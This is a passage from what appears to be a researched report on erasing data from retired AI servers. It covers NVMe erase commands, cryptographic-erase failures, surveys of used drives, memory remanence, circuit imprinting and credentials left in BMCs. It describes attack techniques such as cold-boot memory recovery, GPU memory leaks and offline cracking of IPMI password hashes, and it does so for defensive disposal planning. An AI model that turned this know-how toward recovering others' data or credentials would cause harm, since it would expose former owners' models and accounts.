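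Revision 1 included instructions for each type of device, and Revision 2 drops them. The University of Tennessee Health Science Center still publishes a version of the old tables in *Data and Media Sanitization*. The tables list four ways to Purge a SATA hard disk and require a check after each one except degaussing (erasing with a strong magnet). They also recommend asking the manufacturer how a given model implements the SATA erase command before relying on it, which fits what Wei and colleagues found. According to the tables, most network switches support only Clear, so an owner who wants more thorough erasure has to destroy the switch. That would apply to the 30 switches in the smaller cluster that Core 4 Solutions advertised.

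Instead of the tables, Revision 2 refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA), or any standard their organization has approved. The other main changes, according to the announcement of NIST's final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, are a focus on running a sanitization program across a whole organization, a discussion of how far to trust a manufacturer's erase commands, and more detail on encryption keys, including keys held outside the drive.

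Among the draft's other changes, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against overwriting a drive many times with special patterns, an old military habit that adds very little protection. They also remove almost all the language on verification and say that reading back samples of an erased drive is unnecessary unless the organization requires it. Instead, the operator checks that the tool finished without errors.

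That last change is questionable. One of Wei's drives would have passed a check of its completion status with every file still in place, while reading a few sectors would have exposed the failure in seconds. Under the guidance, organizations should look into errors and anomalies before accepting a result, but that drive reported none. A sample read cannot show what is in the spare area, but it does catch the worst kind of failure, in which the files are left intact.

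### What IEEE 2883 adds

IEEE 2883 dates from 2022 and covers specific commands for specific kinds of drive. It applies to every location that holds, used to hold or could hold user data, according to *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage*, a talk by the standard's editor (Hatfield, 2022). It therefore covers spare capacity, deallocated pages and blocks the drive has replaced because of errors.

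According to *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026), the NVMe specification and the Open Compute Project's specification for data-center drives both use IEEE 2883 to define Purge. A companion standard from 2025 helps organizations choose a sanitization method, and another, on cloud storage, is still in development. The presentation lists what counts as proof of sanitization as an open question.

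Hatfield also has doubts about shredding. IEEE 2883 calls shredding and grinding obsolete because modern media store so much data in small fragments. The NIST draft still lists both techniques but advises against them for all but the least sensitive data. Recent flash chips hold roughly 1 GB per square millimeter, so a 2 mm fragment, the largest the NSA allows for solid-state drives, could contain about 4 GB. Recovering data from a broken chip would be very hard, and nobody is publicly known to have done it, but a company that shreds drives instead of erasing them is relying on that difficulty.

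### The NVMe commands

To erase a node's NVMe drives, a technician first lists every drive in the machine and compares the serial numbers with the operator's inventory. The technician then checks which erase commands each drive supports. The two relevant commands, Format and Sanitize, each have several options.

| Action | What the drive does | Old data in spare or retired flash |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files, then TRIM | Marks pages as free | May remain |
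| Write zeros to every address | Stores zeros in new pages | Some may remain |
| Format, default option | Sets up the drive as empty | May remain |
| Format, user data erase | Erases data by a method the manufacturer chooses | Depends on the manufacturer |
| Format, cryptographic erase | Replaces the encryption key | Unreadable if encryption was sound |
| Sanitize, overwrite | Writes a pattern to all physical locations | Gone, at the cost of wear |
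| Sanitize, block erase | Erases every flash block that can hold user data | Gone, except perhaps in blocks too damaged to erase |
| Sanitize, cryptographic erase | Replaces all encryption keys | Unreadable if encryption was sound |

Format is the riskier of the two because secure erase is off by default. A technician who types the short form of the command may end up with a drive that looks empty but still has its old contents on the chips. Format can also apply to a single namespace, a section of the drive that the server treats as a separate disk. On some drives, formatting one namespace leaves the others untouched. Hatfield classes Format as a simple overwrite that may leave physical copies behind. That seems too harsh for Format's cryptographic option, which makes every copy unreadable.

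Version 1.3 of the NVMe specification added the Sanitize command in 2017. It erases the whole drive, including its caches, and continues after a power cut. The technician starts it and then reads a status log until the drive reports that it has finished. Suhler (2024), who chairs the IEEE working group responsible for the standard, notes in *Storage Sanitization* that nobody can read or write the drive until the operation succeeds. If it fails, the owner may have to destroy the drive. However, the specification lets the technician choose an option that allows a drive to leave this failed state without a successful erase. A disposal firm has a reason to choose it because an unusable drive is worth nothing, so an operator should check which option its contractor uses.

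Ordinary reads can fail after a Sanitize, because flash stores error-correcting codes alongside the data, and a block erase or cryptographic erase leaves codes and data that no longer match. Suhler describes a recent addition to NVMe that lets a drive enter a special state after the erase and return what is on the flash despite the errors. Drives from the A100's time are unlikely to have this feature.

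Time is rarely an obstacle to erasing solid-state drives. A cryptographic erase takes seconds. Overwriting a 3.84 TB flash drive once, at an assumed 3 GB per second, takes about 21 minutes, and a server can erase all its drives at once. One of the used 12 TB hard disks that Core 4 offered would need about 17 hours at 200 MB per second, so a disposal firm with thousands of them would be more tempted to skip or shorten the erasure.

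### How a cryptographic erase can fail

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it writes with a random key stored inside the drive. Replacing that key makes all the old data unreadable, including pages in the spare area and in retired blocks. This works even if the operator never set a locking password. The DGX H100's data drives are self-encrypting, so they can be erased this way.

Hatfield's conditions are that the drive encrypted all the data before storing it, with an algorithm and a key that each have a strength of at least 128 bits, and that the erase removes every copy of the key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to guess. Chandramouli and colleagues worry about how much data one key protects. A 2025 standard recommends at most 1 TiB per key and sets a hard limit of 256 TiB, and Chandramouli and colleagues call the risk on today's large drives "high".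 This looks overstated for a 3.84 TB drive. By the usual mathematical estimate for this kind of encryption, the chance that encrypting that much data with one key reveals anything about it is far below one in a trillion, and practical mistakes matter much more.

The most basic reason cryptographic erase can fail is that the data was never encrypted. Not every drive encrypts its data, and some operators use software instead. If they turn the software on a year after installing the server, old plaintext pages may still be in the drive's spare area. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft therefore rules out cryptographic erase as a Purge if sensitive data was on the drive before encryption started, or if nobody knows whether it was.

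The drive's own encryption can also be badly built. In *Self-encrypting deception* (2018), Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel examined seven consumer models from Crucial and Samsung. In several, the firmware only compared the password with a stored value and did not use it to protect the encryption key. The researchers therefore changed the firmware to accept any password, and the drive then decrypted everything. One Crucial model had a master password that was blank by default.

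Most of these flaws concern locking, so they matter to an operator that sells a locked drive and relies on the lock to protect the data. A flaw in Samsung's 840 EVO also affects erasing. The drive stored its key in flash that the controller remapped like any other, so when the owner set a password, the drive wrote a protected copy of the key to a new page and could leave the old unprotected copy behind. A cryptographic erase that wrote a new key in the same way could also leave the old one on the chips. Samsung's next model, the 850 EVO, did not have this problem. Meijer and van Gastel tested no data-center drives, so their work does not show how common such flaws are in AI servers.

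Damage to the flash that holds the key is another possible cause. In the NIST draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample of the statement they would like manufacturers to publish about cryptographic erase, written for an imaginary "Acme" hard disk. If the disk finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. It also keeps its device logs after the erase. A buyer could ask manufacturers whether their drives do the same, though many do not publish the answer.

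Deleting a drive's encryption key does not protect the data if a copy of the key exists elsewhere. Some operators back up keys or store them with a third party in case they need to recover data. Software encryption usually keeps its key on the same disk, protected by a password. Deleting that key may not remove it, because the controller may leave the old copy on another page. Anyone who has that copy and the password can read the disk. Some buyers get both the drive and the TPM (a chip that stores keys) that unlocks it, so they may not need the password.

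Newer drives can avoid some of this by never storing the keys. Suhler describes a feature called Key Per I/O, in which the server supplies a key with each command and the drive loses the keys when the power goes off. An operator can then make one customer's data unreadable by deleting one key from a central server. Suhler asks how anyone would prove that all copies of that key were gone.

Customers who rent their servers have even less control. If CoreWeave's storage service has cached a company's weights on local disks, the company cannot send those disks a Sanitize command. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that cryptographic erase may be the only method available to owners of data in cloud storage. A customer can encrypt its weights before uploading them and later delete the key itself, but the weights still have to be in plaintext while the model is running.

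It makes sense to do both a cryptographic erase and a block erase on drives that support them. The cryptographic erase covers retired blocks that can no longer be erased, and the block erase covers drives whose encryption was faulty. Hatfield calls an extra pass after a cryptographic erase unneeded, which is true if the encryption works. An outsider cannot check that, so the second erase is worth a few more minutes per drive.

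### Drives that no command reaches

A dead drive can't respond to an erase command, but its flash chips may still work. If only the controller or a power component has failed, a specialist may be able to repair the drive or remove the chips. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that destroying a failed drive may be the only option. Locked drives are less of a problem because many models have a code on the label that lets anyone holding the drive reset it and replace its encryption key without the password.

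*A Study of SSD Reliability in Large Scale Enterprise Storage Deployments* (Maneas et al., 2020) covers about 1.4 million drives in NetApp storage systems. On average, owners replaced 0.22% of the drives a year, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.07% to almost 1.2%. At the average rate, a cluster with 9,600 drives would need about 21 replacements a year, or around 100 in five years. Some of the replaced drives would still respond to commands, because operators also replace drives that seem about to fail. AI servers may wear drives out faster or slower than the storage systems in the study did.

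These drives leave the cluster one at a time, years before it is decommissioned, and often go back to the manufacturer under warranty. The NIST draft treats a drive as outside the organization's control if it is exchanged under warranty and not returned to the organization. An operator that erases every remaining drive at decommissioning can therefore still have lost control of data years earlier.

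Drives can also go unerased because people forget about them. A technician may empty the front bays and overlook the boot drives under the lid. Other drives may be on a shelf as spares, in a node that failed before the rest, or in a management node that the erasing script didn't cover. In one well-known case, a contractor hired by the US bank Morgan Stanley to retire old equipment sold machines that still held customers' data.

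Sanitization certificates show only which drives someone sanitized, so they can't reveal drives that were missed. The NIST draft recommends recording each drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, along with the method, the tool and its version, and the name of the person who verified the result. But unless the operator also recorded each drive when it arrived and when it left its server, there is no list to compare the certificates with. Someone who has 9,590 valid certificates can't tell that ten are missing without knowing that there were 9,600 drives.

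### What researchers found on drives they bought

For more than twenty years, researchers have bought used drives and searched them for data. Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat (2003) did the first well-known study, *Remembrance of Data Passed*. Between November 2000 and August 2002 they bought hard disks on eBay and from other second-hand sellers, copied everything they could read and searched the copies. They found more than 5,000 credit card numbers. One disk seemed to have come from a cash machine in Illinois.

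BT, a British telecoms company that also sold security services, supported a series of surveys of second-hand disks with university researchers. For the survey BT publicized in 2009, Andrew Jones and colleagues bought disks in several countries, and one of the disks held test-launch procedures for a US missile defense system. In 2012 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, paid the security firm NCC Group to do a similar survey, with disks bought mostly through online auctions.

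Later surveys often had commercial sponsors. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire bought disks in the US and UK for Comparitech (2019), a website that reviews security products. Blancco, which sells erasure software, bought drives on eBay with the data recovery firm Ontrack for *Privacy for Sale* (2019). For *In Search of Lost Data* (2021), Janine Schneider and colleagues, a mainly academic group, bought cheap USB flash drives sold as new, because factories sometimes build these with used chips.

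| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat, 2003 | 158 hard disks, 129 readable | 69 had recoverable files (53%), 49 had significant personal information (38%), 12 were properly wiped (9%) |
| Jones and colleagues for BT, 2009 | About 300 hard disks | 34% had data identifying a person or company |
| NCC Group for the UK regulator, 2012 | About 200 hard disks | 48% had some information, 11% had personal data |
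| Hertfordshire for Comparitech, 2019 | 200 hard disks | 59% had recoverable data, 26% were properly wiped |
| Blancco and Ontrack, 2019 | 159 drives | 42% had sensitive data |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2021 | 614 USB flash drives sold as new | 75 had earlier users' data (12%) |

Surveys sponsored by companies with a product to sell did not report obviously higher rates. The regulator found information of some kind on 48% of disks, while Blancco found data it called sensitive on 42%. The bigger difference between the surveys is what they count. The table shows no steady improvement between 2003 and 2019, but it can't rule one out because the surveys used different definitions, sellers and countries.

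Most of these researchers read the drives through the normal connector with recovery software, so they counted drives that nobody had properly cleared and would have missed anything left in spare flash after an overwrite. The USB study is the closest to the problem of leftover data on flash, because its chips had passed through a factory and still held somebody's files.

Drives from hyperscale clusters, the kind that large cloud companies build, should have leftover data far less often than the drives in these surveys. Most of the surveyed disks probably came from individuals and small offices, where one person decides whether to wipe a PC. A cluster operator has identical machines, staff who can erase thousands of drives with one script, and a contract with its disposal firm. In the Blancco study, though, the sellers had all claimed that they had wiped the drives, so a buyer later in the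 resale chain who gets the same assurance from a broker should still check.

### How many drives a cluster would miss

A cluster of 1,200 nodes with eight data drives each has 9,600 drives. If the operator and its contractors failed to erase one drive in a thousand, they would miss 9.6 drives on average. The chance that they would erase every drive is 0.999^9,600, or about 1 in 15,000, so at least one drive would almost certainly leave with its data. The failure rate here is an assumption, because nobody has published a measured one for data-center disposals.

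The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed miss rate | Average number missed out of 9,600 | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9% |

For an even chance of missing none, the operator would have to get the rate down to about 1 in 14,000.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful. A script that fails on one drive may fail on every drive in the same node, and a technician who skips a node misses all eight of its drives. If the operator misses one whole node in a thousand, the average is still 9.6 missed drives, but the chance of missing at least one falls to 70%. If it misses whole racks of four nodes at that rate, the chance is 26%.

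Missing a few whole nodes is more likely to expose model weights than missing single drives from many nodes. One data drive from a DGX H100 has only fragments of each large file, so ten drives from ten different nodes would rarely yield a working model, though the text on them could still be readable. A missed node still has all eight data drives, and may hold the complete weights if it was serving a model. A single boot drive is also a risk, because it is one of a mirrored pair and may hold a whole cached model. The calculation leaves out the cluster's 2,400 boot drives, two per node.

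The surveys don't show how often drives leave with data still on them. Wei's one false success among seven drives comes from a tiny sample of old models, and NetApp's replacement figures count drives that owners removed, whether or not they still held data. An outside auditor could measure the rate by trying to read a random sample of erased drives. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 drives and find no data on any of them. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean drives, three times as many as the cluster has. An operator can do better by comparing the serial numbers of all the drives it ever installed with those on its certificates. No cloud company or AI lab is known to have published the result of such a comparison.

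## What survives in accelerator and main memory

Removing a server's drives leaves its memory in place, and some companies that deal in used accelerators tell customers that data survives there too. Maxicom, a broker operating in Malaysia, says on its *AI Hardware Desk* page that the HBM on A100 and H100 accelerators "retains data through power cycles in some failure modes". The disposal firm EPOKA claims that weights, training data and outputs "persist across storage and system memory". *Enterprise GPU Sanitization* (2026) goes furthest, warning that whoever buys a used GPU server "could steal your AI models". The article appears on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, and promotes Big Data Supply, a company that buys such servers.

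None of them describes a test on an unplugged card. The physics of memory chips and the published experiments suggest that data does not survive unplugging, with a few exceptions that a seller should check for.

### How memory loses its charge

Main memory and HBM are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks through the transistor that acts as the capacitor's switch, so a server typically refreshes every cell every 64 milliseconds.

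Engineers chose the refresh interval to protect the leakiest cells in a hot machine. Most cells hold their charge much longer, and the leak slows by roughly half for every 10 °C of cooling. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), J. Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton cut the power to ordinary computers and found that the memory took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose all its data at normal temperatures. Modules cooled to about −50 °C lost less than 1% of their bits in ten minutes without power. The team recovered disk encryption keys this way, in what became known as a cold-boot attack.

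Some newer memory holds data longer. In *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024), Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues wrote 4 GB of data to DDR4 memory on an FPGA card in a research cloud, then stopped refreshing it. After 18 minutes, 86% of the bits were still correct. Every cell started out charged, so 86% is the share of cells that held their charge. With ordinary data, about half the cells start out empty, so about half the bits would match even after all the charge had leaked away.

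A stored photograph was still recognizable after 18 minutes, though it had a purple tint. A model would fare worse, since fewer than 1% of 32-bit words survived without errors. If bits fail independently at the measured rate, a 16-bit weight has about a one in eleven chance of surviving intact, and one wrong bit in the part that sets its scale can make it thousands of times too large.

During the test, the card stayed in a running machine, with power but without refresh, so an unplugged module from a resold server might behave differently. The team also did not measure the card's HBM.

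Still, as a rough estimate, half of the charge would be gone in about 83 minutes if the loss continued at the same rate. A warehouse might be 20 °C cooler than a card in a running server, which would stretch that to about five and a half hours. Over three weeks the charge would halve about 90 times, leaving almost nothing. This estimate treats all cells as average, so the strongest would hold their charge longer, and an unheated truck in winter could preserve some charge for days. But the surviving bits would be scattered, and a buyer could not tell them from decayed ones.

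Official rules on clearing memory assume that data disappears sooner. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) tells staff to clear DRAM by removing the power and any backup batteries, and calls the effect instantaneous. A 2015 Australian government rule, according to the unofficial site ismcontrol, allowed agencies to clear volatile memory by cutting the power for at least ten minutes. Neither procedure would leave the power off long enough to clear memory that behaves like the DDR4 in Zhang's test. Leaving a server unplugged for a few days at room temperature would cost a seller almost nothing, and most sales take longer than that.

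Switching the machine on again usually destroys any data left in memory. Server memory stores error-correcting codes alongside the data, and at startup the firmware normally writes to every address so that the codes match. The HBM in the A100 and H100 also uses error correction. Halderman's team could get around startup routines by moving cooled modules to another computer, but HBM is sealed into the same package as the processor. Main memory is easier to remove, but some processors, including the AMD EPYC chips in Core 4's nodes, can encrypt it with a new key generated at each start if the operator has turned that feature on.

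A cold-boot attack on a retired node would therefore be a job for somebody in the data hall at the moment of shutdown.

### Leaks on machines that are still running

The warning in the MEXC article comes from research on a different problem, which is that GPUs have often failed to clear memory between programs, so one program could read what an earlier one on the same machine had left. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, note that GPUs historically lacked the safeguards against this that ordinary processors have.

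Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, recovered images and text, including parts of web addresses and email titles, that Google Chrome, Adobe Reader and other programs had left in GPU memory after closing. The attack also worked between customers of a cloud service who used the same GPU one after the other. The researchers attributed this to the physical server staying on when one customer's virtual machine replaces another's, which keeps the GPU powered. A card unplugged for resale loses power, so that explanation does not apply to it.

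*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), which the MEXC article cites, found that some GPUs did not clear local memory between programs. Local memory is a small, fast area on the chip. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, a spying program could collect about 5.5 MB each time it read this area. When another user ran a language model with seven billion weights, this added up to 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer closely.

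The attack recovered the text of answers, and it worked only if the attacker already had a copy of the model, so it does not support the article's claim that a buyer could steal the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf found the weights of the final layer too large to steal in full, so they identified which public model the victim was running and took its weights from the published version. Even if all 181 MB had been weights, they would have been about 5% of a seven-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight.

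Manufacturers had responded unevenly by 1 February 2024:

| Manufacturer | Status of LeftoverLocals |
|---|---|
| AMD | Cards still affected; the company had announced optional fixes for March 2024 |
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips and on at least one older iPad; an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
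| Nvidia, Arm | Not affected, according to the companies |
| Intel | No reply; the two GPUs that the researchers tested did not leak |

The A100s that Core 4 offered are Nvidia products, so LeftoverLocals would not have worked on them even while they were running. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on Nvidia cards, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect this is why Nvidia's products were no longer vulnerable.

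Main memory can also retain data after use. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama put a random marker in each prompt they sent to models on consumer computers, then searched the memory (*The Illusion of Local Privacy*, 2026). They found whole prompts, because the serving software had made several plaintext copies and left them in memory it had not yet reused. Clearing the memory reduced the number of copies but did not remove them all.

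Model weights are an even easier target while a server is on. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a serving program loads the weights into HBM once, where they stay unchanged in large continuous blocks for as long as the service runs. Anyone who could copy the raw memory could work out the model's layers from the pattern. The paper considers attackers who share the network or have physical access to a working server.

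Their paper also undermines part of Maxicom's method for erasing accelerators. Maxicom first destroys the keys of Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which isolates a customer's work from the cloud company, and calls this a cryptographic erase. Jain and colleagues explain that the mode encrypts data on its way to the GPU and controls who can read the HBM, but leaves the weights in the HBM in plaintext. Destroying the keys would not erase them. The A100 does not have this mode. Maxicom's second step, overwriting the HBM with a test pattern, does clear it.

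A cluster can change hands while still powered on, for instance when one company takes over another's racks in a shared data center. Data left in memory is then a risk, and restarting the operating system may not clear it because the memory keeps its power. The seller should overwrite the memory or disconnect the machines from power for at least a day.

### Memory designed to keep its contents

Some memory keeps its data when the power goes off, most importantly Intel's Optane persistent memory. Some servers with eight A100s support 8 TB of it, enough for eight copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight.

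An Optane module may keep readable data after the power goes off, depending on how the operator configured it. In one mode it acts as a large, slow extension of main memory. The module encrypts its contents and discards the key when it loses power, so a buyer cannot recover anything. In the other mode programs can store files on it as they would on a drive, and the key stays on the module. Unless the owner set a passphrase, the module decrypts those files in the next server too. The module looks the same in both modes, so a disposal firm should erase Optane modules as it would drives. Intel stopped developing Optane in 2022, but machines that use it are now reaching the age at which operators sell them.

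Another type, called NVDIMM-N, combines ordinary DRAM with flash. When the power fails, a capacitor powers the module while it copies its entire contents to the flash, and the data is restored at the next start. Unplugging the server therefore clears normal memory but leaves a copy of this module's contents in flash.

Some storage controllers also have a few gigabytes of protected cache for data that the server has not yet written to its drives. If the power is cut, a battery can keep this data for around three days, or flash can keep it for years. Such controllers are more common in storage servers than in AI nodes, whose NVMe drives usually connect straight to the processors. Almost every server also has a coin battery on its main board that keeps the clock running and may preserve some startup settings.

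### Permanent records on the accelerator board

An accelerator board has its own flash memory, but there is very little on it. On Nvidia's data-center cards it contains the firmware that starts the GPU and a small record called the InfoROM. The InfoROM includes the card's part and serial numbers, settings such as whether error correction is on, and counts of memory errors. It also lists the locations of faulty memory that the card no longer uses, but not the data that was in them. (The chip also has factory-fused keys, which identify the device and not its user.)

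A buyer could learn from the card's records how worn it is, and could perhaps trace it to its first owner by the serial number. The firmware and records together take up at most a few megabytes, too little space for a model measured in gigabytes.

Nvidia sells a service that lets owners of DGX A100 and DGX H100 servers keep failed drives, or any defective component, instead of returning them. Its datasheet *Media Retention Services* (2023) says sensitive data may remain in "system memory", but it cites no test and does not mention HBM. Demand for the service does not show that accelerators retain data, because a bank or hospital may find it simpler to keep every broken part than to find out which ones store data.

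Manufacturers' volatility statements list every memory chip on a product and how to clear it. Nvidia's *Jetson Thor Series Modules Certificate of Volatility*, for a small computer used in robots, gives "Power off" as the instruction for clearing 128 GB of DRAM. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility* for an ordinary server lists several parts that keep their contents without power, including voltage regulators and a programmable logic chip, and marks them as containing no user data. A seller of AI nodes could ask the manufacturer for the equivalent document and check it against the parts in the rack.

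### Wear that records old data

Transistors age in a way that can leave a trace of the data they held. When a transistor is held at the same voltage for a long time, charge builds up in its insulation and it switches slightly more slowly, an effect called bias temperature instability. A circuit that held a 1 for weeks wears differently from one that held a 0, and a sensitive enough timer can detect the difference after the data is gone.

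Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Pentimento*, demonstrated this on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that Core 4 also listed in its nodes. They held a random bit constant on each of 64 wires for 200 hours and measured how the signal delay along each wire changed, both on a new board in an oven at 60 °C and on FPGAs rented from Amazon. The delay changed more on longer wires because they pass through more transistors.

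| Original delay of the wire | Change on the new board | Change on the rented FPGAs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 picoseconds | 1 to 2 picoseconds | Up to 0.2 |
| 2,000 picoseconds | 2 to 3 picoseconds | Up to 0.4 |
| 5,000 picoseconds | 5 to 6 picoseconds | Up to 1 |
| 10,000 picoseconds | 10 to 11 picoseconds | Up to 2 |

The effect was weaker on the rented chips. Drewes and colleagues attribute this partly to age, since the chips may have been in use for four years. In a final experiment they acted as the next customer, taking no measurements while the first customer's data was on the chip, then tracking the wires for 25 hours. Wires that had held a 1 recovered visibly faster than those that had held a 0, though the signal was less clear than on the new board.

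The attacker needs the same physical chip, which a buyer of used hardware already has, and must know exactly which wires carried the secret. The data also has to stay constant for many hours, and the imprint fades. On the new board, after the researchers reversed all the values, wires that had held a 1 returned to normal in 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200 hours.

Storage without power does not reliably remove this kind of wear. *Silicon Dating* (2020) used the wear to detect recycled chips, and its method lost only about 7% of its accuracy after aged chips had sat unpowered at room temperature for six weeks. Detecting that a chip has been used is much easier than reading what it stored. However, Drewes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Zick and colleagues aged an FPGA for 922 hours at high temperature, left it switched off for several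 weeks and still recovered data. Zick's team used an external clock far more precise than anything available to a cloud customer, but a buyer with the chip on a workbench could use one too.

Static memory (SRAM), which processors and accelerators use for their caches, can also wear in this way. Each cell has two halves that push toward opposite values when the power comes on. Storing one value for a long time weakens one half, so the cell tends to start up with the opposite value. In *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022), Hovanes, Zhong and Guin stored the same black-and-white image in six small chips and aged them at 85 °C. After 12 hours, the outline was visible from a single chip, and combining all six made it clearer.

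The researchers recovered only part of the image, and they needed a record of how each chip had started up when it was new, so the paper's subtitle, which states that the information "is Stored Permanently", goes beyond what they found. They suggest that a dishonest manufacturer might keep such records, but an ordinary buyer would not have them. More than 80% of cells typically start up in the same state every time, and in about half of all cells the wear only reinforces the existing preference, so no one can recover all the data from a single chip. Combining several chips helps only if all of them held the same data in the same places.

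### Whether imprints could reveal a model

These methods are nowhere near recovering a large model. The 64 bits in the FPGA experiments would hold four 16-bit weights. The accelerators in one of Core 4's compute nodes have 320 GB of HBM, or 2.56 trillion bits, which is 40 billion times the amount in those experiments. The image in the SRAM experiment was larger, at up to 64 kilobits, but that is only about 4,000 weights, and the researchers did not recover all of it.

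A bigger experiment would not solve the problem, because the weights are in the wrong kind of memory for imprinting. They stay unchanged in HBM for months, which is long enough for imprinting, but HBM is DRAM. A DRAM cell has no pair of competing halves, and its one transistor is off nearly all the time. Neither Drewes's team nor Hovanes's looked for imprints in DRAM. The H100 does have SRAM, including a 50 MB cache, but that cache could hold less than 0.1% of what fits in the 80 GB of HBM. The cache's contents also change constantly as the accelerator works through the model's layers, so no weight stays in one place for long.

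A small neural network built directly into an FPGA's circuits would be easier to attack, and Drewes and colleagues mention weights as a possible target. Encryption keys are a more realistic target, because a 256-bit key is only four times the size of what they recovered and a device may use the same key for months. But when they studied an open-source security chip design, they found that most of the wires carrying its secrets were only a few hundred picoseconds long, shorter than any they had tested. On a worn chip, the signal from such wires would be smaller than the signal from the 1,000-picosecond wires, which was at most 0.2 picoseconds.

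The purpose of the FPGAs in Core 4's nodes is not public. Cloud companies often use FPGAs to process network traffic, and sometimes to encrypt it, so those chips could have held a long-lived key. The circuit design may also be stored in flash beside the chip, and if it is unencrypted, a buyer might learn from it which wires to measure. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a resold server. Recovering a key would take a skilled laboratory weeks, and the key's owner would probably have replaced it already.

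An operator worried about this could run the FPGAs with the opposite values before selling them, as Drewes and colleagues suggest for cloud customers. Their results on a new board suggest that even eight days would not be quite enough for the slower wires. Erasing the flash beside the chip takes minutes and removes the circuit design as well.

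## Keys and credentials stored in server controllers

A server contains several small computers besides the main one, and most of them hold passwords, keys or certificates. A key that a laboratory might spend weeks recovering from worn circuits may also be stored in flash elsewhere in the server as an ordinary file. Such credentials take up almost no space, since a typical private login key is about 400 bytes long and a strong encryption key is 32 bytes.

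### When a few hundred bytes matter

A working login left on a server can give the finder access to whatever the company has now, including models it trained after selling the server. Leftover weights expose only the model version the server last ran. If the operator closes the account or replaces the key when the server leaves, the copy on the retired machine is useless, even if nobody erased it.

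A seller cannot revoke a drive's encryption key after the sale, because a buyer who has both the encrypted drive and the key can read the data without contacting the seller.

| Place | What it can hold | Does erasing the data drives clear it? | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Administrators' accounts, a directory password, certificates, logs | No | Factory reset of the BMC |
| DPU | Its own operating system, login keys, network and storage credentials | No | Separate resets of its controller, storage, firmware and network settings |
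| Firmware settings | Startup password, addresses of boot servers, passwords for network storage | No | Reset to defaults |
| TPM | Keys that unlock drives | No | The "clear" option in the startup menu |
| Boot drives | Login keys, access tokens, the scheduler's key | No | Sanitizing them too |
| Management nodes | Secrets for the whole cluster | No | Sanitizing their drives and resetting their controllers |
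| Recent accelerators | An identity key unique to the chip | No | Nothing; the former owner stops trusting the device |

### Passwords in the BMC

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) runs whenever the server is plugged in, and administrators use it to switch the server on, change its settings and reinstall its operating system remotely. Its flash memory stores their accounts and the event log, and can also hold the private key for the BMC's web certificate. Some operators connect the BMC to the company's staff directory so that administrators can use their normal logins, in which case it may also store the password of a directory account.

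Most computers store only a hash of each password, from which nobody can calculate the password. Many BMCs can't do this, as HD Moore explains in *Lights Out* (2026), a talk for the Black Hat security conference. At each login over IPMI, the standard protocol for remote server management, the BMC repeats a calculation that uses the actual password, so it has to store the password in a recoverable form. Manufacturers encrypt the stored passwords, but the BMC needs the key to decrypt them.

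Where the manufacturer puts the key that encrypts the stored passwords determines how many machines' passwords it can decrypt. OpenBMC, an open-source system that several manufacturers build on, derives the key from a file stored next to the passwords. Supermicro compiles one fixed key into its firmware, which anyone can download, so that key decrypts the exported password list of any machine in the affected family. Lenovo keeps a different key for each board in a separate security chip. A copy of the flash alone is therefore not enough to decrypt the passwords, but someone who buys the whole server also gets the chip.

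Nvidia's own security team had found the same weakness in 2023 in firmware from AMI, which supplies many server makers. The team found the encrypted passwords stored beside their keys and recovered the complete list of users. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities in all. Nvidia reported them to AMI for patching, but a patch does not remove passwords from machines already sold.

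A buyer may be able to recover a BMC's password without opening the case. Because of a flaw known since 2013, a BMC sends a value calculated from the password to anyone who starts an IPMI login, and that person can test guesses against it offline. Moore found that 47% of 130,448 management devices on company networks had this flaw. The guessing works on short passwords but not on long random ones.

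An old password matters if it also works elsewhere. Moore counted 1,083 entries with a repeated password that an organization had chosen itself. At least 1,442 Dell controllers still had the default password printed in the manual, and a buyer could learn nothing about the previous owner from it. All the machines he studied were in service, so his figures do not measure how many resold servers arrive with old accounts on them.

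### Cloudborne

The best-known test of what stays in a BMC when a server changes hands used a rented cloud server. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes how the security firm rented a whole physical server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud and noted its serial number. The researchers added an administrator account to the BMC and changed one bit in a comment in its firmware, which marked the firmware without affecting how it worked. They returned the server, then requested servers from a different SoftLayer account until they got the same one.

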